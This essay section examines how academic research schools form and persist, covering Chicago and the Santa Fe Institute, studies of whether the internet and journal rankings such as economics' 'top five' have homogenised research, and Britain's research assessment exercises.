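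Citations are also a poor measure of agreement, as a study by Wójcik and colleagues illustrates. At Chicago, Eugene Fama developed the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices in financial markets fully reflect the available information. The study followed citations up to 2010 of three of Fama's papers and three papers in behavioural finance, which uses psychology to explain why markets go wrong. Saltwater economists cited Fama heavily from the beginning, and economists across the country cited the behavioural papers. From this, Wójcik and colleagues conclude that the two camps converged almost at once.

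That goes too far, because anyone who wants to refute Fama has to cite him. They also define the camps purely by geography, counting universities within 100 miles of the Atlantic or in the Pacific states as saltwater. This rule classes Pennsylvania, New York University and UCLA as saltwater, although their citations place them in the freshwater camp. A rule with this many errors would blur a real division. Even so, the conclusion about finance agrees with that of Önder and Terviö, who found an excess of only 2.8% there. History also supports it. Wójcik and colleagues note that Paul Samuelson, who taught at MIT, developed the hypothesis independently of Fama, so a leading saltwater economist also arrived at the idea that many critics treat as typical of Chicago.

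Hiring data are further evidence of the division. Terviö (2011), in *Divisions within Academia*, looked for groups of departments that rarely hire from one another in economics, mathematics and comparative literature. Economics had by far the strongest division, which was stable over time and matched the freshwater and saltwater camps. The citation data split the same top 16 American departments into exactly the same two groups. Comparative literature also had a significant division, but hiring among the top mathematics departments looked like random matching.

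One would expect this agreement from a research school that places its students with allies. But the two studies are less independent than they seem, because economists tend to cite their old teachers and colleagues. A department that hires from Chicago will therefore cite Chicago more even if its new professors have no distinctive method. Advisers are still important in academic hiring. Facchini and Rueda (2026), in *Expanding Opportunities*, found that graduates of top doctoral programmes increasingly took jobs outside universities and outside the United States over the past quarter-century, but that having an elite adviser still gave a substantial advantage within academia.

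### An institute without departments

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute wanted to avoid the kind of department that Schultz ran so well. In 1982 the chemist George Cowan began to hold weekly discussions with other senior scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Cowan had long worried about the widening rift between scientists and humanists, and thought natural scientists should take the first step towards closing it. *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history, which German compiled from memoirs and interviews, reports that the group agreed on an institute that would award doctorates without having departments, but did not agree on what it should study.

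The Santa Fe Institute's founders incorporated it in 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute, because a treatment centre for alcoholics already owned the name they wanted. Cowan bought the name some months later for $5,000. In the autumn of 1984, the founders invited leading scientists from many fields to two workshops and asked what interested them. Cowan later wrote that they were "picking the people, not the topics". About 90% of those invited came. The physicist Stephen Wolfram attended the first meeting, and in *My Part in an Origin Story* he remembers a slightly dark room with a couple of dozen men, most in their sixties.

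The institute found it much harder to raise money than to attract guests. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, another founder, hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the whole budget for 1986 was $97,000. The institute never became a graduate university. It held workshops, rented a former convent, and invited researchers for temporary stays.

The Santa Fe Institute had both public and private funding in its early years, though people often describe it as privately funded. Its economics programme was privately funded, with $1 million over four years from the bank Citicorp. German also records $250,000 a year for four years from the US Department of Energy, and the same annual amount from the National Science Foundation. Together, the two agencies gave about twice as much a year as Citicorp. Citicorp's money mattered because the bank wanted something unusual.

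### Economics at Santa Fe

Citicorp had lost heavily on loans to Latin America, and its chief executive, John Reed, was annoyed that the bank's economists had not predicted the trouble. He agreed to pay for a meeting in Santa Fe, where ten economists and about ten physicists, biologists and computer scientists spent ten days in September 1987 explaining their subjects to one another. Two Nobel laureates chose the participants, with the physicist Philip Anderson picking the scientists and Kenneth Arrow the economists.

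Arrow was an odd person to lead a rebellion, because he had helped to create general equilibrium theory, which the physicists wanted to attack. In that theory, people choose what is best for them, prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market, and the economist studies the resulting state of rest. Fontana (2009), in *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics*, says that nine of Arrow's ten economists were from the mainstream. They included José Scheinkman of Chicago and Thomas Sargent, one of Hall's original freshwater economists. The scientists were baffled by how rational the people in economic models were, and Anderson asked the economists, "And you guys really believe that?"

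The exception among the ten was Brian Arthur of Stanford, who studied increasing returns, where success leads to more success. Economists usually assume that success limits itself, as when a popular town fills up and gets expensive. An example of increasing returns is the sale of two incompatible kinds of video recorder, each of which becomes more useful as more people own it, because shops stock more films for it. A few chance purchases at the start may put one ahead, and its lead then attracts more buyers until the market is stuck with it, even if the other was better. Economists can't predict from theory which one will win. Arthur also applied the idea to where firms locate, and it may apply to researchers too. If they go where other researchers already are, a small accident could decide which city becomes the cluster.

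The institute made Arthur the first director of its economics programme, which opened in 1988. In *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics* (2018), Arthur recalls that he didn't know what the programme should do and telephoned Arrow for advice. Reed answered that the team could do what it liked, as long as it dealt with the foundations of economics and was "not conventional". There were also no other economists down the hall to ask why the team was doing things differently.

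The team's main method became the agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated people each follow rules and the researcher watches what they produce together. Arthur explained the need for it with an example named after El Farol, a bar near the convent. In the example, 100 people enjoy the bar only if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if it predicts a quiet night and all stay at home if it predicts a crowd. They therefore have to try different rules of thumb and drop those that fail. An economist can't solve this by working out what a perfectly rational person would do, but can simulate it on a computer.

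John Holland, a computer scientist from Michigan, gave the simulated people a way to learn. His genetic algorithm keeps a population of rules, scores each by how well it has worked, and breeds new rules from the best. Arthur, Holland and others used it to build an artificial stock market whose traders kept revising their rules for predicting prices. Prices stayed close to what standard theory predicts when the traders revised their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised them more often. The model therefore implied that the standard theory was a special case, which was a larger claim than any made at the 1987 meeting.

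By 1996 the group called its approach the Santa Fe perspective and had listed how it differed from mainstream economics. Its economists studied economies that may never reach equilibrium, in which people differ from one another and learn by trial and error. Fontana calls the years from 1988 to 1996 the programme's "strongly heterodox" period.

The distinct approach did not last long at the institute. Its science board wanted quick turnover of researchers, and each new director of the programme had different interests. From 1995 Lawrence Blume and Steven Durlauf led it back towards standard economics. In 1997 Durlauf co-wrote an introduction with Arthur that set the Santa Fe perspective against the mainstream. Nine years later he and Blume wrote in the introduction to the next volume in the series that its models did not reject the mainstream. The programme ended in 2004, when its director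 replaced it with one on behavioural science. Many of its ideas survived in the work of people who had left the institute.

### How distinct was Santa Fe?

Fontana, Arthur and the institute's own history give no measurement to compare with the 16% for economics departments. Without one, careful readers can disagree. Fontana cites two reviewers of the 2006 volume, one who thought its papers were quietly subverting standard economics and another who thought they belonged squarely within it.

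Önder and Terviö's method would hardly detect Santa Fe, because it assigns each paper to its contact author's university, and most of the institute's economists kept their posts at Stanford, Michigan or Wisconsin. A better test might be to compare what the same people wrote before, during and after their visits, or to ask readers to sort anonymous papers by where the authors had worked.

The ideas predated the institute. In an interview with the Santa Fe Institute, Arthur says that related work on complexity had existed in Europe for decades, and that economists had long had their own ideas about economies out of balance. Fontana adds that increasing returns and agent-based models began elsewhere, and that the institute brought them together and got the credit. Combining old ideas can still produce a distinct approach, but the institute then seems more like the place where people assembled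 the approach than its source.

The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni visited complexity institutes in Europe and the United States and found that hardly any had microscopes, benches or other laboratory equipment. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, gives three causes for the Santa Fe Institute's reliance on computers. The founders were mostly physicists, who were used to mathematics and computing. They had planned a huge campus with facilities for every discipline, but couldn't afford it. And when the institute moved to a small building in a residential area in the 1990s, the neighbours and the town opposed any hazardous equipment. Li Vigni rejects the usual explanation, that complex systems can only be studied by simulation.

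The first cause seems much the strongest. Some of the founders had run simulations for nuclear research at Los Alamos, where one of them, Nicholas Metropolis, had supervised the construction of the lab's first computer. The economists were already building their artificial stock market before the dispute with the neighbours was settled. The lack of money and the neighbours' objections may explain why the institute didn't add laboratories later, which would have brought in different people.

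### Formed or selected?

A place may have a distinct approach because it changes the people who come, or because it attracts people who already agree. Santa Fe seems mainly to have attracted people who already agreed. Arthur had written a long list of objections to standard economics by 1979, five years before the institute existed, and was working on increasing returns when he met Arrow in 1982. Holland had already spent two decades on his algorithms. Reed's condition that the work be unconventional would also have put off anyone happy with mainstream economics.

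Some researchers didn't have this approach when they arrived, though. David Lane came from Minnesota as a specialist in statistics and probability, later worked on artificial societies, and helped Arthur name the Santa Fe perspective. Arthur and Holland might never have built an artificial stock market together if they hadn't met at the institute. It gave its recruits new collaborators and several years in which they didn't have to satisfy colleagues, and this changed their work even when their beliefs stayed the same.

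Chicago had a much better chance to shape how people thought, since it kept its students for years, taught them all the same tools and made them defend their work in front of their teachers. Emmett's account is mostly about this training. But students also chose to apply to Chicago, professors chose whom to admit, and friendly departments chose whom to hire. The hiring pattern Terviö found could come from any of these steps. Chicago didn't select only for agreement, since in 1995 it hired Richard Thaler, who had co-written one of the behavioural papers against Fama's hypothesis.

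Following economists who changed universities would separate the two explanations. If Chicago shapes its economists, those who arrive from a saltwater university should gradually cite and work more like their new colleagues. If it selects them, they should already resemble Chicago economists before they arrive. Önder and Terviö reconstructed each author's career from 1977 to 2010, which is nearly what this test needs, but used the careers only to assign papers to universities.

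The answer matters to anyone trying to create a new approach on purpose. The alignment programme Refine lasted only three months. Arthur and Holland came to Santa Fe with unusual ideas they had been developing for years, and Chicago's students had years of training ahead of them. Refine's recruits mostly had neither, so its failure to produce a radically new agenda is weak evidence about whether a programme with either would succeed.

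### The places that nobody writes about

Chicago and Santa Fe are famous because they were distinct and successful, so they can't show how often a cluster becomes either. Van Overtveldt's list has this weakness, since plenty of forgotten departments must also have had hard-working economists who argued a lot. Emmett's explanation has the same weakness. To find out whether workshops create a school, someone would have to count how many of the departments that copied the whole system remained ordinary.

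By about 2010 there were more than sixty complexity institutes around the world, but a large number of them took much the same approach as Santa Fe, so counting institutes would greatly overstate how many independent lines of work there were. Li Vigni, who interviewed 170 people for a study of the field, found that many of the founders had visited Santa Fe or read its books. More than a thousand students had attended its summer schools, where they learned a common set of tools. Such an institute was also cheap to copy, because it needed only offices, computers and visitors. There were exceptions, such as a Max Planck institute in Dresden whose physicists had their own idea of complexity and made no reference to Santa Fe.

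Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences* recounts that the Santa Fe Institute's founders wanted a general theory of complex systems and officially gave up on it in 1995, after a journalist mocked the field in an article called "From complexity to perplexity". Complexity never became a discipline with its own departments and doctorates in most universities. Young researchers who spent time at a complexity institute could find it hard to get a permanent job afterwards, because they had to persuade physicists that their work contained enough physics. Some of the institutes seem to have closed. Histories of distinct clusters leave out some of the people who joined them, and a researcher who wanted to join one in the 1990s might reasonably have worried about ending up among those people.

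A department can also do very well without a strong approach of its own. Stanford was the fourth most influential university in Önder and Terviö's data, and its economists showed almost no overall preference between the freshwater and saltwater camps. It leaned freshwater in some fields and saltwater in others, as did Yale, Columbia and Michigan. In general, economists at more influential universities had weaker preferences for either camp.

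## Whether the internet has made research in different places more alike

Önder and Terviö counted citations from 1990 to 2010, when email and electronic journals spread through universities. If the internet weakens local approaches, the effect should have begun about then. People who believe it has weakened them often confuse three claims: that a researcher's location no longer affects how much they produce, that researchers have spread out, and that researchers in different places have come to study the same questions in the same ways. Only the third, if true, would mean that local research schools are disappearing. Each claim can be true without the others. A biologist may need one particular laboratory and still share every assumption with biologists on other continents, and an economist may move to a famous department without producing more there.

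### Does it still matter where a researcher works?

Researchers at famous universities publish more than others, but perhaps only because those universities hire people who would publish a lot anywhere. Kim, Morse and Zingales tested this in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* (2009) by comparing the same person's output at different universities, allowing for age and rank. They followed 3,262 economics and finance professors who had worked at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. They measured output in journal pages, gave more weight to pages in much-cited journals, and divided each article's pages among its coauthors.

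In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five university could expect to produce 1.68 more of these weighted pages a year, a gain of 60% over the average of 2.79. By the 1990s, that gain had almost vanished. Of the 25 economics departments, 17 had a clearly positive effect on their members' output in the 1970s. In the 1990s, only two did, and nine had a clearly negative effect.

Good colleagues seem to have been part of the early advantage. In the 1970s and 1980s, professors published more when the people around them were productive, but in the 1990s they published slightly less. Kim and colleagues think that better communication let researchers get the same help from people elsewhere. Among articles with at least one author at a top-25 university, the share with a coauthor outside the top 25 rose from about 32% in the early 1970s to 61% in 2004. The share that colleagues at a single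 university wrote together stayed at around 6%. Salaries rose most at the universities whose effect on output had fallen most, as one would expect if professors had once accepted lower pay in return for useful colleagues.

The internet probably doesn't explain all of this change, because joint work with outsiders grew steadily from the early 1970s, about two decades before the internet reached most professors. Kim and colleagues accept that fax machines and overnight mail may explain the gradual rise. One local influence also lasted. Professors published less in departments where many of their colleagues had stopped publishing, and this was as true in the 1990s as in the 1970s.

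Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, came to a very different conclusion about the life sciences. They too followed people who moved, in this case 25,845 scientists in the United States who changed institution once. For each move, they took the gap in average output between the old institution and the new one, leaving out the mover, and estimated how much of that gap the mover closed. In simplified form:

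share due to the institution = change in the mover's log output / gap in average log output between the two institutions

The logarithms make this a comparison of percentage differences. The share is 0 if scientists' output doesn't change when they move, and 1 if it matches that of the average scientist at the new institution. Chandra and Xu estimated that it was between 0.5 and 0.6. So if scientists at the new institution produce twice as much as those at the old one, a mover can expect to produce about 40% to 50% more than before. Scientists who moved to a more productive institution closed more of the gap than those who moved to a less productive one, perhaps because people keep the skills they have already learned.

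Chandra and Xu checked the ten years before each move and found no sign that scientists got offers from better places because their careers were already taking off. They also found about the same effect for moves since 1995 as for all moves since 1945, and concluded that easier collaboration at a distance had not weakened the influence of institutions. That comparison is less convincing, because the longer period includes the shorter one and a moderate decline could be hard to see.

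Their explanation is also less settled than their main estimate. In an earlier draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024), they put the institution's share at 40% to 50% and credited star researchers with 20% to 25% of that share. In the later version, star researchers account for about two thirds of the institution's share.

Both pairs of results come from comparing the same people at different institutions, which removes much of the effect of good hiring. Kim and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each elite university in each decade, relative to universities outside the 25, while Chandra and Xu pooled moves between all kinds of institutions and measured how far a newcomer's output approaches the local average. Fame could stop helping while large differences remain between equally famous places. Neither design can distinguish a place that improves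 the work from one whose name makes journals more willing to accept it.

The subjects probably matter more than the methods. An economist in the 1990s needed data, a computer and comments on drafts, which could come by email. A life scientist also needs a laboratory. Chandra and Xu's star scientists bring laboratories and students with them, and the institutions with the largest effects tend to spend more on research and on large instruments, though this doesn't prove that the spending causes the effects.

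They found no extra gain from moving to a city with more scientists. The benefit seems to come from the institution, so clustering several institutions in one city may add little to the output of each. A scientist who becomes more productive after a move may still work on the same kind of problem as before.

### Where the leading researchers are

The most productive economists remained concentrated at elite universities, even if working there no longer made them more productive. In Kim and colleagues' data, the gap in average output between professors at the top 25 universities and those elsewhere grew from 0.55 weighted pages a year in the 1970s to 1.44 in the 1990s. Productive researchers gathered at universities with highly ranked undergraduate programmes and strong past records, which suggests that they went for the prestige or the colleagues.

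Freeman, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *High and Rising Institutional Concentration of Award-Winning Economists*, found the same pattern among prize-winners. They traced the careers of 5,782 people who had won any of 170 academic awards in 18 fields. The economists among them had spent half of their academic time at eight institutions: Harvard, Chicago, MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Yale, Berkeley and Columbia. All but Chicago are on the saltwater side of Önder and Terviö's split. A rough calculation from their figures puts the effective number of institutions employing prize-winners at about 25 in economics and about 70 in physics.

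Economics was also the only one of the 18 fields in which concentration was rising. Freeman and colleagues point to the importance of prestige in economics and to how readily economists move. Economists have no laboratories to leave behind when they change universities. Easy communication may also have helped them move, since someone who can keep working with old coauthors from anywhere can choose a university for its prestige.

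Across cities, however, leading scientists were becoming more concentrated in most fields. *Finding stars* (Rodríguez-Pose, Xiang and Lee, 2025) mapped 200,000 leading scientists across 3,635 cities for each year from 2019 to 2023. New York, Boston, London and the San Francisco Bay Area were home to 12% of these scientists but well under 1% of the world's population. The pandemic forced scientists everywhere to try working remotely, but it did not reverse the concentration. Beijing's rise into the top ten was a rare change in the ranking of cities.

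Freeman and colleagues' finding that most fields are spreading out can still be right. They studied a small elite by institution over many decades, while Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues studied a much larger group by city over five years. If a chemist leaves Harvard for a hospital across the river, Harvard's share falls but Boston's stays the same. Five years is also a short time to identify a trend.

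*Star Scientists, Innovation and Regional and National Immigration* describes the careers of 5,401 highly cited scientists from 1981 to 2004. These scientists became more concentrated, because they tended to leave places where few others worked in their discipline for places where many did. But over the same years, high-impact articles came from a wider range of places.

None of this shows that the internet caused the crowding, and patent data suggest it had the opposite effect. *Information Technology and the Distribution of Inventive Activity* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2015) compared patenting in American counties in 1990–95, before most firms were online, with patenting in 2000–05. Patenting grew by 27% overall and by 50% in the quarter of counties that had patented most, but it did not grow in the half that had patented least. However, the gap between leading and lagging counties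 hardly widened where firms had invested heavily in internet technology.

Clancy gives figures for this effect in *The Internet and Access to Distant Ideas*. Among counties with low internet adoption, patenting grew 5.4% a year faster in highly inventive counties than in less inventive ones. Among counties with high adoption, the difference was 0.4%. The effect was strongest for patents whose inventors lived far apart, as one would expect if the internet helped people in remote places find partners. Forman and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have caused both the internet adoption and the patenting, and company inventors may behave differently from academics. Still, the most likely explanation is that inventors were clustering for other reasons and the internet slowed this down.

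### How far ideas travel

Researchers who live in a few cities can still share their ideas with everyone else. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39.35 million publications from 3,794 cities between 2000 and 2022. It estimates how strongly distance discourages researchers in different countries from writing papers together, allowing for how much each city publishes and which countries tend to work together. Distance became a greater obstacle to joint work over this period, with the coefficient rising from 0.37 to 0.48. It had much less effect on citations, for which the equivalent coefficient never went much above 0.02 and has been falling since 2001.

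Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 researchers who moved to another country. Before the move, they worked mainly with people in their country of origin, and afterwards mainly with people in their new country. The mix of countries their citations came from changed much less.

Even so, researchers in most countries favour work from their own country, and they cite American papers more, and Chinese papers less, than each country's output would predict. Wu and colleagues allowed for these national preferences before estimating the effect of distance, so their near-zero result applies to physical distance, not to national borders.

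A citation is also weak evidence that a paper influenced anybody, since researchers cite some work only out of courtesy or habit. *Being together in place as a catalyst for scientific advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2023) therefore surveyed people who had published papers in 15 fields in 2015, and asked each of them how much two of the works they cited had influenced their paper. They rated each work from 1, if their paper would have been very similar without it, to 5, if it had motivated the entire project. The survey covered about 12,000 cited works.

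Authors reported that work done at their own institution influenced them more than work done elsewhere. This difference appeared mainly at very short distances. It was greatest when the colleague's work was on a very different subject from the author's own, judging by a computer comparison of titles and abstracts. An engineer might gain more from a linguist down the hall than from another specialist in the same problem, whose papers the engineer would have read anyway.

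If this is right, being in one place still helps make research distinctive, because it gives each institution its own mixture of subjects. Arthur and Holland's artificial stock market at Santa Fe is a good example. But Duede and colleagues asked only about work that authors had cited. Most conversations between an engineer and a linguist presumably lead to no citation, so the survey can't show how often such conversations change anyone's research. It also can't prove that physical proximity caused the influence. Response rates ranged from 13% to 34%, depending on the field.

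### Did online journals narrow what researchers cite?

The sociologist James Evans, one of Duede's coauthors, had earlier warned about the effects of researchers doing most of their reading online. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), he used a database of 34 million articles, with information on when journals became available online. As more issues appeared online, authors cited newer articles and fewer different articles and journals, and more of their citations went to a small number of them.

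Evans attributes this to the efficiency of online search. People leafing through a printed volume come across articles they weren't looking for, while people who search and follow links soon arrive at what other researchers already think is important. This saves time, but it may lead a field to agree too soon. Grim raised a similar concern using simulated scientists, whereas Evans had evidence about real ones.

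Within months, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) challenged this in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They measured how widely researchers as a whole had spread their citations over more than a century and found that citations had become less concentrated. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, their measures included the percentage of papers that received any citation and the percentage of papers needed to account for half of all citations.

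Evans and his critics could both be right, because they asked different questions. Evans asked what happened to citations when a journal went online, and Larivière and colleagues asked what happened to citations overall. Scientists now publish far more papers, so there are many more citations, and some papers that would once have received none now get a few. That could spread citations more widely even if online access concentrates them. Suppose that growth alone would have raised the effective number of cited papers in a specialty from 100 to 150, and that online searching reduced it by 20. The number would still have risen to 130.

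Larivière and colleagues' result is good evidence against the most alarming version of Evans's claim, that science as a whole draws on an ever smaller set of papers. It doesn't rule out that online access has some narrowing effect. That would require comparing journals that went online with similar ones that hadn't yet.

Open Access News (2008) raised the further possibility that researchers with access to more literature look at more papers but cite fewer, since another study had found that they request many more articles. They might be exploring neighbouring topics, or their wider reading might help them pick out the few papers that matter. In either case, counting citations would make their reading look narrower than it is.

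### How easier contact can divide researchers

The economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson predicted in 1996 that easier communication could divide researchers by subject while bringing distant places together. In their model, people can absorb only a limited amount of information, and online tools let them choose what to absorb.

Suppose a geneticist has time to follow ten other researchers. Without the internet, all ten are in the geneticist's department, and only two work on the same problem, because nobody else within reach does. With the internet, the geneticist can follow ten people who work on that problem, perhaps including the two local ones. In that case, the share of links to the same place falls from 100% to 20% and the share of links to the same topic rises from 20% to 100%, so homophily by topic has replaced homophily by place.

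The geneticist could also use the same freedom to find ten people in ten different subjects, so easier contact doesn't have to divide a community. The result depends on whom researchers look for when distance no longer limits their choice, and most have good professional reasons to look for specialists in their own problem.

Goldstein (2020), in *Communication Costs in Science*, tested this prediction using NSFnet, a computer network that the US National Science Foundation began in 1985 and that later became part of the internet. Universities joined through regional networks, whose managers decided when to connect, so individual researchers had little say in the timing. Goldstein compared 108 leading universities before and after they joined, using papers in 20 fields from 1981 to 1999.

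After a university joined, its papers received about 0.55 more citations each, roughly 10% above the earlier average of 5.65. The number of papers did not increase. When Goldstein accounted for each university's existing trend, the rise in citations shrank to about 4%. The quarter of universities with the lowest average faculty pay saw no clear gain.

Citations changed as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had predicted. Once two universities were both on the network, researchers at one became 8% more likely to cite the other's work in their own field and 3% less likely to cite its work in a different field. Joint papers did not become more common, but this may not hold for every field, because earlier studies of BITNET, another early network, had found more collaboration among engineers at connected universities.

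Goldstein's evidence has two limitations. First, 89 of the 108 universities joined in 1986 or 1987, so there was only a short time when many universities were connected and many others were not. This makes the estimates for later years less reliable. Second, the fields are broad, with all of physics counted as one. Goldstein shows that researchers turned towards their own discipline, which is not quite the same as splitting into small groups by topic.

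More recent evidence points the same way. Duede and colleagues describe a study of tens of thousands of employees at a large technology company who had to work from home during the pandemic. These were office workers, not scientists, but although they could all easily reach one another, their contacts became more separated into groups, with fewer links between distant parts of the company.

### Schools of place and schools of topic

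The internet has probably partly replaced schools based on place with schools based on topic. Connected universities drew more on each other's work within a field and less on work from other fields, and distance now has almost no effect on international citation once national preferences are accounted for. A young economist in a remote department can follow a debate at Chicago almost as closely as someone who works there.

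But it is too strong to say that schools of topic have replaced schools of place. Schools of topic are much older than the internet. Members of Price's invisible colleges swapped drafts by post, and the original freshwater economists worked at several universities in the 1970s. Schools of place may also survive, because reading the same papers is a weak substitute for years of training in a Chicago workshop or in Liebig's laboratory. None of these studies examined whether training has become less local.

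If schools of thought now form somewhat less around places and more around topics, researchers in the same field could become more likely to share mistakes. Specialists working in ten isolated departments each have different colleagues in other specialties who might notice a bad assumption. If those specialists talk mostly to one another instead, the assumption can spread to all ten departments without being heard by the colleagues who might have questioned it. Closer contact also helps researchers correct mistakes, because news of an error can spread just as fast once somebody finds it.

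Nobody in this literature has directly measured whether places within a field have become more alike in their ideas, though this is the most important claim. Publication counts and home addresses can't show it. Citations are only a little better, since researchers also cite work they disagree with, as Fama's critics do.

A direct test would have readers or a computer guess which university anonymous papers came from, as one might for Santa Fe, but using papers from several decades. If the internet has made local approaches less distinct, the guesses should be less accurate for later papers, and accuracy should have fallen sooner at universities that joined NSFnet first. The test would also have to follow individual researchers, to tell whether they changed their approach or their universities hired different people. It would have to separate the internet's effects from those of other changes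 in the same decades, including changes in how departments decided whom to hire and promote.

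## Whether journal rankings and benchmarks narrow research

When a department hires or promotes someone, most of its members don't have time to read the candidate's work, so the names of the journals that published it are a convenient shortcut for judging it. If departments everywhere trust the same few journals, researchers in different places have a reason to do the same kind of work, even if they never talk to one another.

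### How a ranking could narrow a field

Research begins to narrow when universities or governments treat publication in certain journals as the main evidence of good work. Young researchers who want a permanent job then choose projects likely to get published in those journals, and departments prefer candidates who have published there. The people they hire later teach students and referee papers, so the next generation is judged by the same standard and has fewer teachers who know other approaches.

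A modest disadvantage can compound quickly. Suppose 20% of young researchers use an unpopular approach, and they are half as likely as the others to get the publications they need for a permanent job. They will make up 11% of those who get permanent jobs. If students then take up approaches in the same proportions as their professors, and those using the unpopular approach face the same disadvantage, its share falls to about 6% in the next generation and 3% in the one after.

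The arithmetic is the same whether editors reject the approach out of prejudice or because it produces worse papers, so an approach's decline alone does not show that a ranking was unfair. The example also assumes that every department uses the same ranking. The approach could survive in departments that used a different ranking on which it did well.

### Tenure and the top five

Economists call their most prestigious journals the "top five": the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) followed the careers of economists whom the top 35 American departments had hired on the tenure track, a trial period that ends in a permanent post or departure. Publishing in the top five strongly influenced who got tenure and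 how soon. Yet a substantial share of influential work appeared in other journals, so a department that relies on the list will overlook some good research. Heckman and Moktan think this reliance encourages careerism at the expense of creativity.

Some evidence also suggests that economists choose projects to suit journals. *'Many-citedness'* (D'Ippoliti, 2017) describes an anonymous survey of 426 economists in which 67% said they chose topics based on their chances of publishing the results they expected. One in five deliberately avoided citing work from low-ranked journals. The first answer is ambiguous, since a topic can be hard to publish on because editors dislike it or because it is unlikely to produce worthwhile results.

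Measures of this kind seem especially likely to discourage research that crosses disciplines, and D'Ippoliti cites work by Ismael Rafols and colleagues (2012) as evidence that they do. One likely reason is that most leading journals belong to a single discipline. An economist and a sociologist who study divorce together may write a good paper that is too sociological for the top five economics journals and too economic for the best sociology journals. D'Ippoliti also found that Italian economists were more likely to cite people whose politics were close to their own, so a ranking based on citations partly measures how many others share a researcher's politics.

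Articles in the top five also cite one another heavily. *Citation Patterns in Economics and Beyond* (Aistleitner, Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2018) reports that 27.5% of the citations in these journals from 2009 to 2013 went to articles in the same five. The equivalent figures for five leading journals in psychology, sociology and political science were between 8% and 12%, and for general physics journals 20%. But a set of five specialised physics journals had almost the same figure as economics, 27.3%. A high figure may mean only that researchers work on closely related problems, not that their profession is unusually closed.

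### Did the work become more alike?

Pressure to publish in a few journals can't be the whole explanation for why some kinds of economics research narrowed and others did not, because economists doing each kind wanted to publish in the same journals. *Unveiling Specialization Trends in Economics Research* (Galiani, Gálvez and Nachman, 2023) examined 24,273 articles that leading general economics journals published between 1970 and 2016. Since the 1990s, articles on pure theory and on statistical methods have covered a narrower range of topics. Applied articles, which use data to study particular questions, covered a wider range, and researchers in medicine, psychology and law cited them more. Articles that combined theory with an application also broadened.

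More recent data show a similar mixture. Galofré-Vilà (2026), in *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals*, examined all 7,628 articles published in the top five from 2000 to 2024. The share of theory fell, while development, labour and public economics grew. When the articles are sorted into ten fields, their shares over the whole period give an effective number of about 8.9 fields, out of a maximum of ten. So the top five do not confine economists to a few subjects.

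The top five economics journals may confine economists to fewer methods. Galofré-Vilà finds that the journals' priorities have converged and that their editors increasingly favour empirical work that bears on policy. Even *Econometrica*, which has traditionally published theory, gives less of its space to microeconomics than it did in the early 2000s. Economists can probably publish on almost any subject in these journals, as long as they use a method that editors trust. This variety of subjects gives little protection against a flaw in that method.

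The leading institutions changed much less than the topics. More than 40% of the articles had at least one author at one of nine American universities, including Chicago, Harvard and MIT. Two of the five journals also have close ties to particular departments. Recent editors of the *Journal of Political Economy* came from Chicago, and those of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* from Harvard. Aistleitner and colleagues cite Baghestanian and Popov's finding that such in-house journals favour their own university's graduates. A ranking may therefore help a few research schools spread their standards to everyone else, rather than weakening all schools equally.

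Galofré-Vilà's map of citations shows no obvious freshwater and saltwater camps. Chicago is in a group with Berkeley, which is strongly saltwater, while Harvard and MIT are in another. This would be expected if shared journals had eroded the old division, but it is weak evidence because Galofré-Vilà used far fewer journals than Önder and Terviö and grouped the universities by a different method.

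### The British research assessments

The British government has panels grade each university's research every few years, formerly in the Research Assessment Exercise and since 2014 in the Research Excellence Framework. The results influence league tables and government funding. Critics say this system has driven out heterodox economists, meaning those outside the mainstream. Some of these economists argue, for example, that financial crises arise from the normal working of an economy, or build models in which people differ from one another, as the Santa Fe economists did.

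Lee (2007), in *The Research Assessment Exercise, the state and the dominance of mainstream economics*, argued that using the Diamond List, a set of mainstream journals, to rank departments led those departments to favour mainstream economists in hiring and promotion. Lee predicted that heterodox economists would keep at most a token presence in a growing number of departments. Lee, Pham and Gu (2013), in *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, modelled how the assessments and departments' own decisions reinforced each other, to explain why heterodox economics gradually disappeared and mainstream economics became more uniform from 1992 onwards. According to Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'*, they found that research funding had become concentrated in around a dozen departments, the ones most likely to publish in Diamond List journals.

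Dammerer, Kapur and Stockhammer, in *The Research Excellence Framework 2014, journal ratings and the marginalisation of heterodox economics*, examined which journals had published the articles universities submitted to the 2014 assessment, and how well journal ratings predicted the grades. In an LSE blog post about the study, *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021), they call their findings fully consistent with Lee's argument. They think economics is an extreme case because its line between the mainstream and everyone else is unusually rigid.

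This is the closest match to the whole mechanism, from ranking to hiring to the loss of an approach. But Lee was a heterodox economist with a stake in the result, and the decline might have happened without any assessment. American departments have no national assessment and still rely on the top five journals, so the British government may only have formalized an existing pressure. A better test would compare British departments that depended heavily on assessment money with those that had other income. If the assessments caused the decline, heterodox economists should have disappeared sooner from the first group.

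### Do rankings let outsiders compete?

Defenders of rankings reply that good journals select for quality, and that rankings help unknown researchers who write excellent papers. A committee that ignored journals might rely more on the reputation of a candidate's adviser, and Facchini and Rueda found that elite advisers already give their students a substantial advantage.

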